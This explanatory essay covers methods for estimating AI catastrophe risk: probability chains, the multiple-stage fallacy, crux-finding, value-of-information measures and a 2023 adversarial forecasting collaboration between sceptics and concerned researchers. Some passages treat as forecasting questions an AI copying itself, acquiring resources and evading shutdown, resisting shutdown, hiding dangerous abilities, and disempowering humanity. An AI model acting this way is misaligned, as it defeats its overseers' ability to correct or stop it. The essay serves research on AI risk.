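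They doubt that the overestimate is large. They say that if you list the reasons a friend might miss a party, you'll probably think of nearly all the likely ones. But people know from experience why friends miss parties, and nobody has experience of living alongside extremely powerful AI.

Carlsmith's chain has the opposite limitation. AI systems could seize power without all six premises being true, so he treats the product of their probabilities as a lower bound. We can't combine the two methods to conclude that the risk lies between their answers, because they measure different things. Carlsmith's estimate stops at 2070, while the others cover thousands of years and define catastrophe differently.

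### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for decades, thinks people shouldn't estimate an outcome's probability by multiplying the probabilities of many steps. *Multiple Stage Fallacy* explains his objection with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance of the nomination.

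Silver may have been right to think in 2015 that Trump would probably lose. His mistake was in the later stages, where he should have imagined that Trump had already won several times and was clearly a stronger candidate than he had seemed. Silver knew how conditional probabilities work, but it is hard to change your mind as much about an imagined surprise as about a real one.

Yudkowsky thinks people make two other common errors. They treat a step as necessary when the outcome could happen without it. They also avoid giving very high probabilities, so adding steps lowers the final probability even if each answer sounds reasonable. A sceptic can exploit this by listing more steps. Yudkowsky calls the method "doomed" and recommends never using it.

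This objection applies to the superforecasters' 5% for disempowerment. By that point in Carlsmith's argument, people have built powerful systems that are hard to align, deployed them and suffered a trillion dollars of damage despite any earlier warnings. A world like that has probably handled AI badly. We can't tell from the 5% alone whether the superforecasters took this into account and still expected a recovery, or were thinking of the more competent world they actually expect.

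One of Yudkowsky's examples was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work. Kaufman defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). He agrees that people can misuse it but says his own probabilities were conditional. He had also wanted cryonics to work and had decided beforehand what probability would persuade him to sign up. Businesses routinely use the same method to predict how many visitors to a website will become customers, and he says it works much better than guessing the total. This precedent is useful, but businesses can measure how many people complete each step, and nobody can measure how often AI disempowers humanity.

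Carlsmith replies that a short argument can hide necessary steps, and that some events do require many things to happen. He also tried reducing his argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He gives this result little weight, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises and had tried to keep his answers consistent. A better test would give some forecasters three premises and others six, with neither group seeing the other version.

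Multiplying conditional probabilities is mathematically correct, so Yudkowsky's objection is about whether people can estimate them. Length alone is not a reason to dismiss a chain, but a low total from a long chain is suspect if every answer is between 30% and 70%.

### Conditions for catastrophe and conditions for survival

The direction of a chain matters as much as its length. Suppose a catastrophe requires six conditions, each with a 70% chance given the earlier ones. The risk is

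0.7⁶ ≈ 12%

Suppose that survival requires six conditions, such as solving alignment, getting every company to use the solution and keeping governments from racing. If each has a 70% chance, humanity has a 12% chance of surviving, so the risk is 88%. Each estimate sounds moderately confident. Someone can get a low risk by listing what has to go wrong for a catastrophe, or a high one by listing what has to go right for survival.

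The two results are compatible because the 70% refers to different events in each case. A person with consistent beliefs should get the same risk from either list. Carlsmith reworded his six premises as reasons for safety, converted each probability to match, and got a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe. But he was converting numbers he already had, while people who see only one list have nothing to keep their estimates consistent with the other.

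Two of Carlsmith's reviewers thought he had chosen the wrong direction. Nate Soares argued that survival is what needs many things to go right, and Lifland wanted the argument to be about reaching a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely, rather than avoiding catastrophe. *AMTAIR* uses the same framing. If safety requires success in five areas and each has an independent 10% chance of failure, there is a 41% chance that at least one fails. The disagreement is partly factual. Survival requires every laboratory to be careful if one badly run laboratory could destroy humanity, but not if other people and systems could contain the damage.

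The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler found in 1994 that people tend to judge an event more likely when it is *unpacked*, or described through its separate causes. For instance, people's estimates for dying of heart disease, cancer and other natural causes add up to more than their estimate for dying of natural causes as a whole. Listing separate routes to an AI catastrophe, such as misuse, takeover and gradual loss of control, could likewise make catastrophe seem more likely, while listing separate ways to survive could make it seem less likely.

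Unpacking can therefore produce the opposite error to the multiple-stage fallacy. Ten independent routes to catastrophe with a 10% chance each give a total risk of 65%, even though no single route seems likely. Kaufman suggests checking the parts against the total. Someone who gives a 50% chance to a war, 50% to a war with Russia and 50% to a war with China has made a mistake, unless they think a war with one would always mean a war with both. Asking for both the total and the parts would expose similar mistakes about AI.

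### Ten steps to transformative AGI by 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, used a longer chain to estimate when AI will arrive. They wrote it for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. Their standard is high. *Transformative AGI* must be able to do nearly all valuable work for no more than a human would cost, and people must already have deployed it at scale. They give these probabilities, each assuming the earlier steps have happened:

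| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns skills faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| People build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
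| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% |
| **Product** | **0.4%** |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipate the charge of a multiple-stage fallacy, and concede that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They reply that their steps are general enough to cover many routes to AGI, and that they adjusted their probabilities for earlier steps. For example, they expect chip factories to grow much faster in a world close to AGI, and they expect more war and regulation there because AGI would threaten people's jobs and countries' power.

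It isn't clear that they adjusted enough. They count war as a risk partly because an invasion of Taiwan, and the sanctions that followed, would shut down most of the world's production of AI chips. But they have already assumed, earlier in the chain, that chip production has grown massively. If it has, war probably hasn't stopped it, and 70% is too low a probability for avoiding such a war. They acknowledge that some steps might make more sense in a different order but don't work through the alternatives.

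AI has advanced a great deal since 2023, which bears mostly on the first two steps. If someone in late 2026 considered both steps certain, the total probability would rise from 0.4% to only 1.7%. If they were also certain that AI could work for less than $25 an hour, it would rise to 10%. Being certain of all five technical steps would give only 38%, because any of the five possible derailments could still happen before 2043.

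The cost of running AI is therefore the most useful step to check. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based their 16% partly on an estimate that the human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. They thought that computers were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains and would improve at most about 100-fold within 15 years. They allowed for the possibility that AGI would need far less computation than a brain, so evidence that it does would count directly against their estimate. Such evidence could come from measuring what it costs AI to do an hour of skilled work in as many occupations as possible.

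Forecasts gathered by April 2026 mostly put AI of roughly this kind before 2043, which makes 0.4% look much too low. But those forecasts don't all require cheap robots or deployment throughout the economy. Someone could expect AI to do nearly all office work by 2030 and still agree with Allyn-Feuer and Sanders about robots. Even if their 0.4% is badly wrong, others can use the list of steps to find which of their estimates caused the error.

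### The case against a single probability

Multiplying more carefully won't help if the answers shouldn't be single probabilities. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology), Lohn (2026) argues that a probability mixes up randomness with ignorance. We don't know how a die will land because the roll is random, whereas with AI the problem is more that we don't know what the possible outcomes are.

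Suppose you have seen three sides of a die. One has a star, two are blank, and you know nothing about the other three. Lohn gives three answers to the question of whether a star will come up:

- *Belief* is the strength of the evidence for it. You know of one star on six sides, so it is 1/6.
- *Plausibility* is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it. Two sides are definitely blank, so it is 4/6.
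- *Probability* could reasonably be 1/3, since one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures your ignorance. Lohn therefore suggests describing an opinion about AI with three numbers that add up to one: confidence that a catastrophe will happen (C), confidence that it won't (N) and ignorance (I). He calculates a probability from the first two:

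p = C / (C + N)

Someone with C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and I = 0 has a p(doom) of 25%, and so does someone with C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and I = 0.996. The first thinks they have all the evidence they need, while the second thinks almost nobody knows anything. People can also have the same Belief in catastrophe but very different probabilities if they disagree about the evidence against it.

Lohn doesn't apply this to chains of premises, but doing so shows how much uncertainty their totals can hide. Take six premises, each with C = 0.3, N = 0.1 and I = 0.6. His formula gives each a probability of 75%, and multiplying these gives 18%. If the evidence on each premise is independent, the Belief that all six are true is 0.3⁶, or less than 0.1%, while the Plausibility is 0.9⁶, or 53%. Almost all of the 18% therefore comes from what the person doesn't know, although it looks like a measured risk.

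The method's results depend on the choice of rule. Lohn's formula leaves ignorance out of the calculation, but another standard approach splits it evenly between the two outcomes. That would raise the probability of a star from 33% to 42%, and the second person's p(doom) from 25% to about 50%. The choice matters just as much when combining opinions. Lohn considers two experts who are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will happen and put all their remaining confidence in it not happening. Their combined Plausibility of catastrophe is 4% under one rule and 32% under another, because the second rule counts conflict between experts as ignorance. Lohn accepts that such varied results are an important shortcoming, and that experts may be no better at estimating Belief than probability.

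His practical advice doesn't depend on any of these formulas. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe. Researchers could do the same for each premise in a chain. The superforecasters' 5% for disempowerment might reflect good evidence that people could regain control of dangerous AI, or merely a lack of evidence that they couldn't. Only people who hold the first position should expect to defend it with evidence about how people would regain control.

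## What a crux is and how to measure one

Comparing two people's answers premise by premise shows where they differ, but not what would change their minds. Carlsmith and the superforecasters were furthest apart on whether damage from AI would end in disempowerment, but that question is a crux only if its answer would change someone's overall view.

### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality, or CFAR, runs workshops on reasoning and teaches a way to look for cruxes in conversation. Suppose two people disagree about whether middle-school students should wear uniforms. They look for a second statement that they also disagree about and that both consider decisive, such as that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another by their clothes. If the supporter would give up on uniforms if this were false, and the opponent would accept them if it were true, they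 have found a *double crux*. The technique has five steps:

1. Find a disagreement. It can be a difference in confidence, such as 60% against 90%.
2. Define the terms and choose a specific test case.
3. List what would change your mind, then compare lists with the other person.
4. Imagine the crux settled each way, and check that your view really would change.
5. Repeat, if necessary with the crux itself, until you reach something you can look up or test.

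CFAR counts finding a double crux as progress even before anyone settles it, because the two people now agree about what the original question depends on.

The two imaginary people from Growiec and Prettner's tree put the risk at 73% and 4%. They disagree only about whether transformative AI will arrive in the period, so that question is a perfect double crux for them.

There is little evidence about how well the technique works with real people. In its explanation, CFAR reports no experiments, asks readers for anecdotes and admits that finding cruxes still involves "some form of magic". In *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, Duncan Sabien labels its status "Preliminary/tentative". CFAR has reported several hundred successes, but the critic Gregory Lewis couldn't tell whether it was counting people who found the technique helpful or disagreements the technique had resolved.

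Lewis (2017) argues in *Contra double crux* that double cruxes are rare on subjects where reasonable people differ. A statement may be decisive for one person and not the other, or both may accept a consideration but weigh it differently. CFAR itself mentions people with eight reasons for a view, any five of which would be enough, so refuting one wouldn't change their conclusion. Lewis also thinks the technique's benefits come from what CFAR asks of people beforehand, including humility, good faith and curiosity. An experiment could test this by teaching some pairs the full technique and asking others only to be humble and curious.

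### Different answers, same conclusion

People can disagree sharply about a question whose answer would change neither person's conclusion. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes a 2023 project that brought together people sceptical of AI risk and people concerned about it. The median concerned participant gave an 80% chance that the US government would require testing of AI systems before deployment by 2030, while the median sceptic gave 10%. No question in the project divided the two medians more. For the median member of each group, the answer made no difference to the probability they gave of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

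The median concerned participant and the median sceptic both gave a 5% chance that most experts would agree by 2030 on a theoretical solution to the alignment problem. Such a solution would have cut the median concerned participant's estimate of catastrophe from 25% to 2%, but would not have changed the median sceptic's.

Surveys that record only people's answers therefore can't identify cruxes. If U is the catastrophe and C is the event a possible crux asks about, researchers need three numbers from each person: P(U), P(C) and P(U|C), the probability of catastrophe if C happens. The probability if C doesn't happen follows from these:

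P(U|not C) = (P(U) − P(C) × P(U|C)) / (1 − P(C))

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, the data behind the report, a sceptic with the alias Eve gave a 15% chance to a set of serious AI-assisted cyberattacks. She put the risk of catastrophe at 3% whether or not they happened, so this question isn't a crux for her.

### Value of information

A crux is also a matter of degree, since an answer that would move someone from 90% to 10% matters more than one that would move them to 60%. *Value of information* (VOI) measures how much a person expects an answer to change their estimate. To calculate it, Rosenberg and colleagues start with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a new probability p is from an old one q:

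D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

They then weight the two possible changes by how likely the person thinks each answer is:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

The result is the improvement a forecaster can expect in their *log score*, the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%.

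In their example, someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. They give a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown, in which case they would put the risk at 28%. If it can't, they would put it at 15.7%. With logarithms to base 10, the calculation is:

| Answer | Chance | New estimate | Divergence from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do this | 35% | 28% | 0.00797 |
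| AI can't | 65% | 15.7% | 0.00267 |

VOI = 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267 = 0.0045

The most informative possible question would be whether AI will cause a catastrophe, with an oracle to answer it. Its value equals the person's present uncertainty, or *entropy*:

−0.2 log 0.2 − 0.8 log 0.8 = 0.217

The crux's VOI is therefore about 2.1% of the maximum. VOI is also the expected fall in entropy, here from 0.2173 to an average of 0.2128.

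Rosenberg and colleagues consider this question relatively informative, although 2% of the maximum seems low for an answer that could move someone from 20% to 28%. For changes of this size, VOI grows roughly with the square of the change. If the two possible estimates were 36% and 11.4%, twice as far from 20%, the VOI would be about four times as large, or 8% of the maximum.

The percentage of the maximum also makes it easier to compare people who start from very different estimates. At 25%, the maximum is 0.244, while at 0.1% it is only 0.0034, because someone at 0.1% is already almost sure what will happen.

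Rosenberg and colleagues call an event a *red flag* if it would greatly raise someone's estimate of the risk, however unlikely the event is. A question about a red flag can therefore have low VOI. One of their examples is a pair of AI disasters by 2030, the second worse than the first. This would have raised the median sceptic's estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1.3%, but the median sceptic gave it only a 0.25% chance. For a person with those numbers, the question's VOI would be about 0.7% of the maximum. Red flags are more useful to a government choosing what should trigger an emergency response, while VOI is probably more useful to someone deciding which forecasts to pay for.

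### Value of discrimination

An answer can teach two people a lot and leave them as far apart as before. *Value of discrimination* (VOD) measures how much an answer would narrow or widen the gap between them. Their disagreement, J, is the divergence between their estimates a and b, counted in both directions:

J = D(a, b) + D(b, a)

VOD is their disagreement now minus their expected disagreement once they know the answer:

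VOD = J now − (P(C) × J if C + P(not C) × J if not C)

The two people will usually have different values for P(C), so Rosenberg and colleagues combine them by multiplying the two odds and taking the square root of the product.

Suppose Alice puts the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would put the risk at 90% if AI made the economy grow at a transformative rate before 2030, and below 1% if it didn't. But Alice gives such growth a 1% chance, while Bob gives it 44%.

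| | Alice | Bob | Disagreement (J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1% | 40% | 0.710 |
| If growth happens | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| If it doesn't | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.005 |

The combined chance of growth is 8.2%, so

VOD = 0.710 − (0.082 × 0 + 0.918 × 0.005) = 0.705

This is 99.3% of the maximum, which is their entire current disagreement. A question with a positive VOD is a *convergent crux*. Alice and Bob would both move up after one answer and down after the other, so a convergent crux doesn't have to make people meet in the middle.

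A *divergent crux* has a negative VOD. For example, suppose Bob gives a 20% chance that researchers will find a convincing solution to the alignment problem. His estimate would fall from 40% to 10% if they did and rise to 47.5% if they didn't. Alice gives a solution a 1% chance, and her estimate would stay at 1% either way. The combined chance of a solution is 4.8%, so the expected disagreement rises from 0.710 to 0.869. Researchers most likely won't find a solution, which would make Bob more worried but leave Alice's estimate unchanged.

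This result depends heavily on how the two chances are combined. With Bob's 20% instead of the combined 4.8%, the expected disagreement would rise by 5% rather than 22%. Neither person believes the 4.8%, so a VOD isn't the change in disagreement that either expects.

Rosenberg and colleagues also calculate how much one person expects another to learn, using the second person's changes in estimate and the first person's P(C). In the example about economic growth, Bob expects Alice to learn nearly 40 times as much as she expects to learn. A difference this large gives them something to bet on.

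### How far a sceptic can expect to move

Someone whose estimate is very low can't consistently expect to raise it much. The total risk includes the catastrophes that happen along with C, so it must be at least P(C) × P(U|C). Rearranging gives

P(C) ≤ P(U) / P(U|C)

If a sceptic puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1%, the chance that new evidence will one day raise their estimate to at least 1% is at most 0.1% / 1%, or 10%. Out of 10,000 equally likely futures, the sceptic expects 10 to end in catastrophe. If their estimate reached 1% in 2,000 of those futures, and 1% was the right estimate at that point, those 2,000 alone would include 20 catastrophes, more than the 10 expected in total. The limit applies to any amount of evidence, provided the sceptic responds to it consistently. By the same calculation, their chance of ever reaching 25% is at most 0.4%.

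The limit is much higher in the other direction, since someone at 25% can consistently give up to a 76% chance of falling to 1%. So if a sceptic and a concerned person both expect new evidence to bring their estimates together, they will usually expect the concerned person to move further.

The same limit helps explain why a single question rarely closes a large gap. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 0.1% and a concerned person puts it at 25%, and both would move to 80% if an event happened and close to zero if it didn't. The sceptic could give the event at most a 0.125% chance, while the concerned person would have to give it about 31%. They would have to agree almost completely about what the event meant but differ 250-fold about how likely it was. Rosenberg and colleagues note that in an earlier tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-term developments in AI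 while disagreeing about extinction, which is nearly the opposite pattern.

They add that if such a question existed, the two sides would already disagree less. This is plausible if the evidence about the event is easy to share, but Alice and Bob could keep disagreeing about economic growth for years. If they found the question, they would know what to argue about, but they might still have to wait until 2030 for the answer.

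### Conditional trees

Good cruxes are rare, so it matters how researchers look for them. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a method based on interviews. The researchers asked 21 experts and three superforecasters for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. In interviews of about an hour, most participants then described a series of increasingly strong warning signs, typically for 2030, 2050 and 2070, and how each would change their estimate. These signs form a *conditional tree*, a simple Bayesian network that ends in extinction or survival. The researchers offered $1,000 to participants whose interviews led to the most valuable questions.

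They turned the signs into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the answers. Eight sceptical superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and the most promising questions went into a longer survey that allowed about 20 minutes for each. The survey software checked that P(U) was larger than P(C) × P(U|C) and asked people to revise answers that broke this rule, so the survey could also reveal inconsistencies in one person's view of one event.

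McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with 10 popular ones from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). Among those due later, theirs were 11 times as informative, but that result wasn't statistically significant. Their best question, about whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and society would respond ineffectively, was worth 6.3% of the maximum on average, while the best popular question was worth 0.28%. Concrete harms from AI made up 20% of the topics in the interviews, compared with 7% on the websites.

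The comparison made it easy for the new method to do well, because people on forecasting websites choose questions for many reasons besides what they reveal about extinction. A harder test would be to ask experts for informative questions without using a tree. The ratings also came from only eight people, who on average put the chance of extinction at 0.25%, and one person who found a question very informative could raise its average rating a lot.

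The quick first round may also have discarded some good questions. As a check, the researchers kept one low-scoring question, picked at random, about AI making purchases on its own. The experts in the longer survey ranked it second of the seven questions they rated for 2030. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened 10 questions from the project to public forecasting, so a much larger group can now estimate how likely the warning signs are.

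### Overlapping cruxes

Adding up the values of several cruxes can be misleading. If two questions always have the same answer and each is worth 2% of the maximum, learning both answers is still worth only 2%. Many possible cruxes about AI overlap in this way. For example, an AI that can write and release improved versions of itself is probably also more likely to show signs of seeking power.

Rating questions separately can also miss questions that are valuable only when answered together. Suppose someone thinks a catastrophe will happen if and only if exactly one of two rival countries develops advanced AI, and gives each country an independent 50% chance of doing so. Learning about either country alone would leave their estimate of catastrophe at 50%, so each question has a VOI of zero. Learning about both would move the estimate to 0% or 100%.

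Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask participants to imagine the answers to several questions at once, so they couldn't say how the cruxes would interact. McCaslin and colleagues did this for four of their best questions by asking the superforecasters about all 2⁴ = 16 combinations of yes and no. Doing the same for the 33 questions that participants in the 2023 project answered quickly would take 2³³ combinations, or more than eight billion. As with consistency checks, researchers have to choose a few combinations that seem likely to matter.

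### Cause or evidence?

"What would you think if C happened?" can be read as a question about what C would *cause* if everything else stayed the same, or about what C would be *evidence* of. Rosenberg and colleagues believe most of their participants answered the question about evidence. One concerned participant said that a year of economic growth above 15% would lower their estimate to perhaps 25%, because it would be evidence that people had built AGI and survived the year.

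The difference matters most for policies. Here is an invented example in which a law reduces the risk from AI, whatever AI turns out to be like:

| AI in 2030 | Chance | Chance of the law | Risk with the law | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks alarming | 30% | 80% | 20% | 30% |
| Looks tame | 70% | 10% | 1% | 2% |

Someone with these beliefs would put the risk at about 16% if they heard that the law had passed, and about 4% if they heard it hadn't. The first figure is higher because governments mostly pass the law when AI already looks dangerous, even though the law itself makes everyone safer. People can therefore use a list of cruxes based on evidence to decide what to watch for, but researchers have to ask a separate question about causes to find out which policies would help.

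Two people may also imagine different events when they read the same question. If a question asks whether an AI will resist being shut down, a concerned person may picture it defying powerful governments, while a sceptic pictures a minor incident that only technically counts. They would then seem to disagree about what the event means for the risk, although they might agree about either case. When writing their questions, McCaslin and colleagues tried to anticipate cases that would count as a "yes" for the wrong reason. Asking each participant to describe the likeliest "yes" would show whether they succeeded.

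## Adversarial collaborations on AI risk

In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree jointly design a test or questions meant to settle their disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues measured cruxes in one such project, where sceptical and concerned forecasters spent eight weeks debating AI risk and writing questions together. Breaking the disagreement into parts hardly changed the forecasters' estimates, but it revealed a good deal about why they disagreed.

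### How the method works

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman pioneered adversarial collaboration out of frustration with debates in which scholars talked past each other and cited only the evidence that suited them. *Bioethics and the value of disagreement* describes four steps in which the two sides work out exactly where they disagree, agree on what evidence would settle it, gather that evidence together, and publish the results jointly, whoever turns out to be right. Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, two psychologists who study forecasting, have since promoted the method. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues describe it in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* as opposing scientists jointly designing decisive tests.

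In practice, the tests rarely settle the disagreement. In the 1980s, the psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had reached opposite conclusions about whether people work harder towards goals they helped to set. In joint experiments, they traced much of the difference to how each had treated participants who had no say in their goals. Both had been right about their own experiments, but Erez had simply told these participants their goals, while Latham had also explained the reasons.

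For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) contacted 87 people from 18 adversarial collaborations to ask how the projects had gone, and 29 people from 13 projects replied. Asked whether either side had changed its mind, roughly ten people (34%) said yes, seven (24%) said no and twelve (41%) gave a more complicated answer. Those who reported a change said that both sides had moved about equally or that their opponent had moved towards them. Nobody said the results favoured the opponent, and five complained that the opponent hadn't moved enough. One participant said that people don't change their minds much but do become a little more open-minded.

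Most of the 29 respondents rated the work as better than their other research, and 27 would do it again, though nine of those only in the right circumstances. But the sample favors the method, since everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished a project. Isch and colleagues found one project that had broken down, and nobody from it replied. Tetlock also advocates the method and is one of the researchers behind the AI project, so a survey by outsiders would be useful.

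Adversarial collaborations in other fields face two difficulties. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* argues that one or two joint experiments won't resolve a debate that has lasted a decade. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* warns that when every theory has to make a prediction about the same experiment, the experiment may test something peripheral to all of them. Both problems are worse for AI risk, because nobody can run an experiment on human extinction. At best, the two sides can agree on earlier events that would be informative and wait to see whether they happen.

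### Who took part in the 2023 project

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the project in April and May 2023. In its larger tournament the year before, four months of discussion had hardly changed either side's views (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never seen the best arguments for worrying about AI, so the institute gave a smaller group more time and more help in the new project.

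The 11 sceptics had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament, and had explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put that chance above 10%. The first recommendations came from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

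Before the project began, the organisers asked the sceptics to read a series of essays on why this century might be decisive, along with other material on AI risk. Most of the debate took place on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Most sceptics also attended three question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

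Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Every two weeks, the organisers turned about 11 of the most promising into forecasting questions, for a total of 33. Participants spent up to ten minutes on each, then about an hour on each of four questions.

### How far the estimates moved

The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The medians moved slightly closer together, but the sceptics' mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%. Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

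In the concerned group, six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised one. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously than they had expected. GPT-4 had just come out, and many leading figures in AI signed a public statement about the risk of extinction while the project was running. The group's estimates fell by 55 percentage points in total. These three people account for 38 of those points, including 30 from one person who went from 60% to 30%.

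The discussions had a smaller effect. One participant lowered their estimate from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over but doesn't kill everyone, which the project didn't count as a catastrophe. Another lowered theirs by about five points after seeing evidence that suggests *Homo sapiens* wiped out other human species less often than they had assumed. The project had no comparison group of similar people who followed the news that spring but didn't take part, so even these figures are only self-reported.

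Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) published the project in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates: Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration*. They had considered four explanations for the lack of change in the two groups' views: the groups might not understand each other, or they might disagree about the next few years, the more distant future, or something more fundamental than AI.

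### Did the two sides understand each other?

At the end, the organisers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. Sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for alarm is mostly theoretical. Concerned participants attributed much the same arguments to them. Sceptics, in turn, correctly reported that the concerned group thought alignment was technically hard, progress was fast and developers had incentives to be careless. The main mismatch was over the precautionary argument that an extreme danger deserves attention even if it is unlikely. Sceptics attributed this argument to the concerned group more than that group made it themselves.

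This makes simple misunderstanding an unlikely explanation. However, the organisers themselves judged how similar the answers were. A stricter test would show outsiders a mixture of arguments and ask which came from people who believed them. Some participants also complained that the other group had misunderstood them, and three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics. The report calls its evidence on this point "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another, and "moderate" seems right.

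### What the next few years could settle

If the two groups disagreed mainly about the near future, some event by 2030 should bring their views closer. The table lists some of the most informative questions, with each group's median value of information as a percentage of the maximum.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 2.4% | 0% |
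| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2.0% | 0% |
| Most experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 1.5% | 0.01% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 0% | 0.5% |

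Apart from the question about evaluators, evidence that would change one group's views would mostly not change the other's. The concerned group wanted to know about alignment. The sceptics doubted that AI would want to kill everyone or be able to, so they wanted to see lethal technology or an AI actually seeking power.

Individuals had better cruxes than their groups did. If each participant could learn the answer to only their own best question, the median gain would be 5.3% of the maximum for the concerned group and 9.5% for the sceptics. These figures are much higher than those in the table because people in the same group often had different best questions. This makes it less likely that a short list of cruxes will account for most of the gap between two camps.

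Six questions had no informational value for the median member of either group. They included whether the American economy would grow by an average of at least 4% a year and whether AI would write hit apps and academic review articles. Two others among the six were about instrumental convergence, which both groups considered important to the risk. One asked whether researchers would publish at least four demonstrations of it, and a participant replied that this wouldn't be very difficult. In making the disputed idea measurable, the project had lost the part that people disagreed about, a problem that researchers on consciousness had also described.

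### The best convergent crux

The question that did most to bring the groups together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI could devise ways to copy itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation in the wild. This was the strongest convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

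Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with the pair in the middle of the ranking, a sceptic with the alias Blake and a concerned participant called Yael:

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gives the finding a 15% chance and Yael gives it 31.5%, which combine to about 22%. On the logarithmic measure, learning the answer should reduce their disagreement by 5.35%. Rosenberg and colleagues convert this into 1.2 of the 22.7 points, but weighting the two possible gaps directly gives only about 1.0.

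Even that small reduction depends on whose probabilities you use. With Yael's 31.5%, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because people with consistent beliefs can't expect their own estimates to rise or fall on average, and Blake's estimate will hardly change whatever happens. With Blake's 15%, the expected gap is 20.9 points, because Blake expects Yael to turn out to have been too worried.

Members of the same group also disagreed about what the finding would mean. Five concerned participants would raise their estimates by 5 to 20 points. Another, with the alias Ume, would lower theirs from 60% to 3%. Ume reasoned that a dangerous AI clever enough to do all this would probably be clever enough to hide it, so an AI that openly showed these abilities would most likely be aligned. Others thought the finding would show that testing worked, or would push governments to act.

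The groups also disagreed on a longer-range question, whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The concerned group's median was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%, and every sceptic gave a lower figure than every concerned participant. But across the two groups, ten people thought such growth would be a sign of higher risk, eight thought it would be a sign of lower risk, and four saw no connection. Vincent and Stella, both in the concerned group, disagreed on this. Vincent would put the risk at 60% with the growth and 14% without it, because AI that transforms the economy would also be powerful enough to be dangerous. Stella would put it at 1% with the growth and 20% without it. Stella noticed that the question didn't count anything produced by AI outside human control, so a "yes" would mean that people had managed to control very powerful systems.

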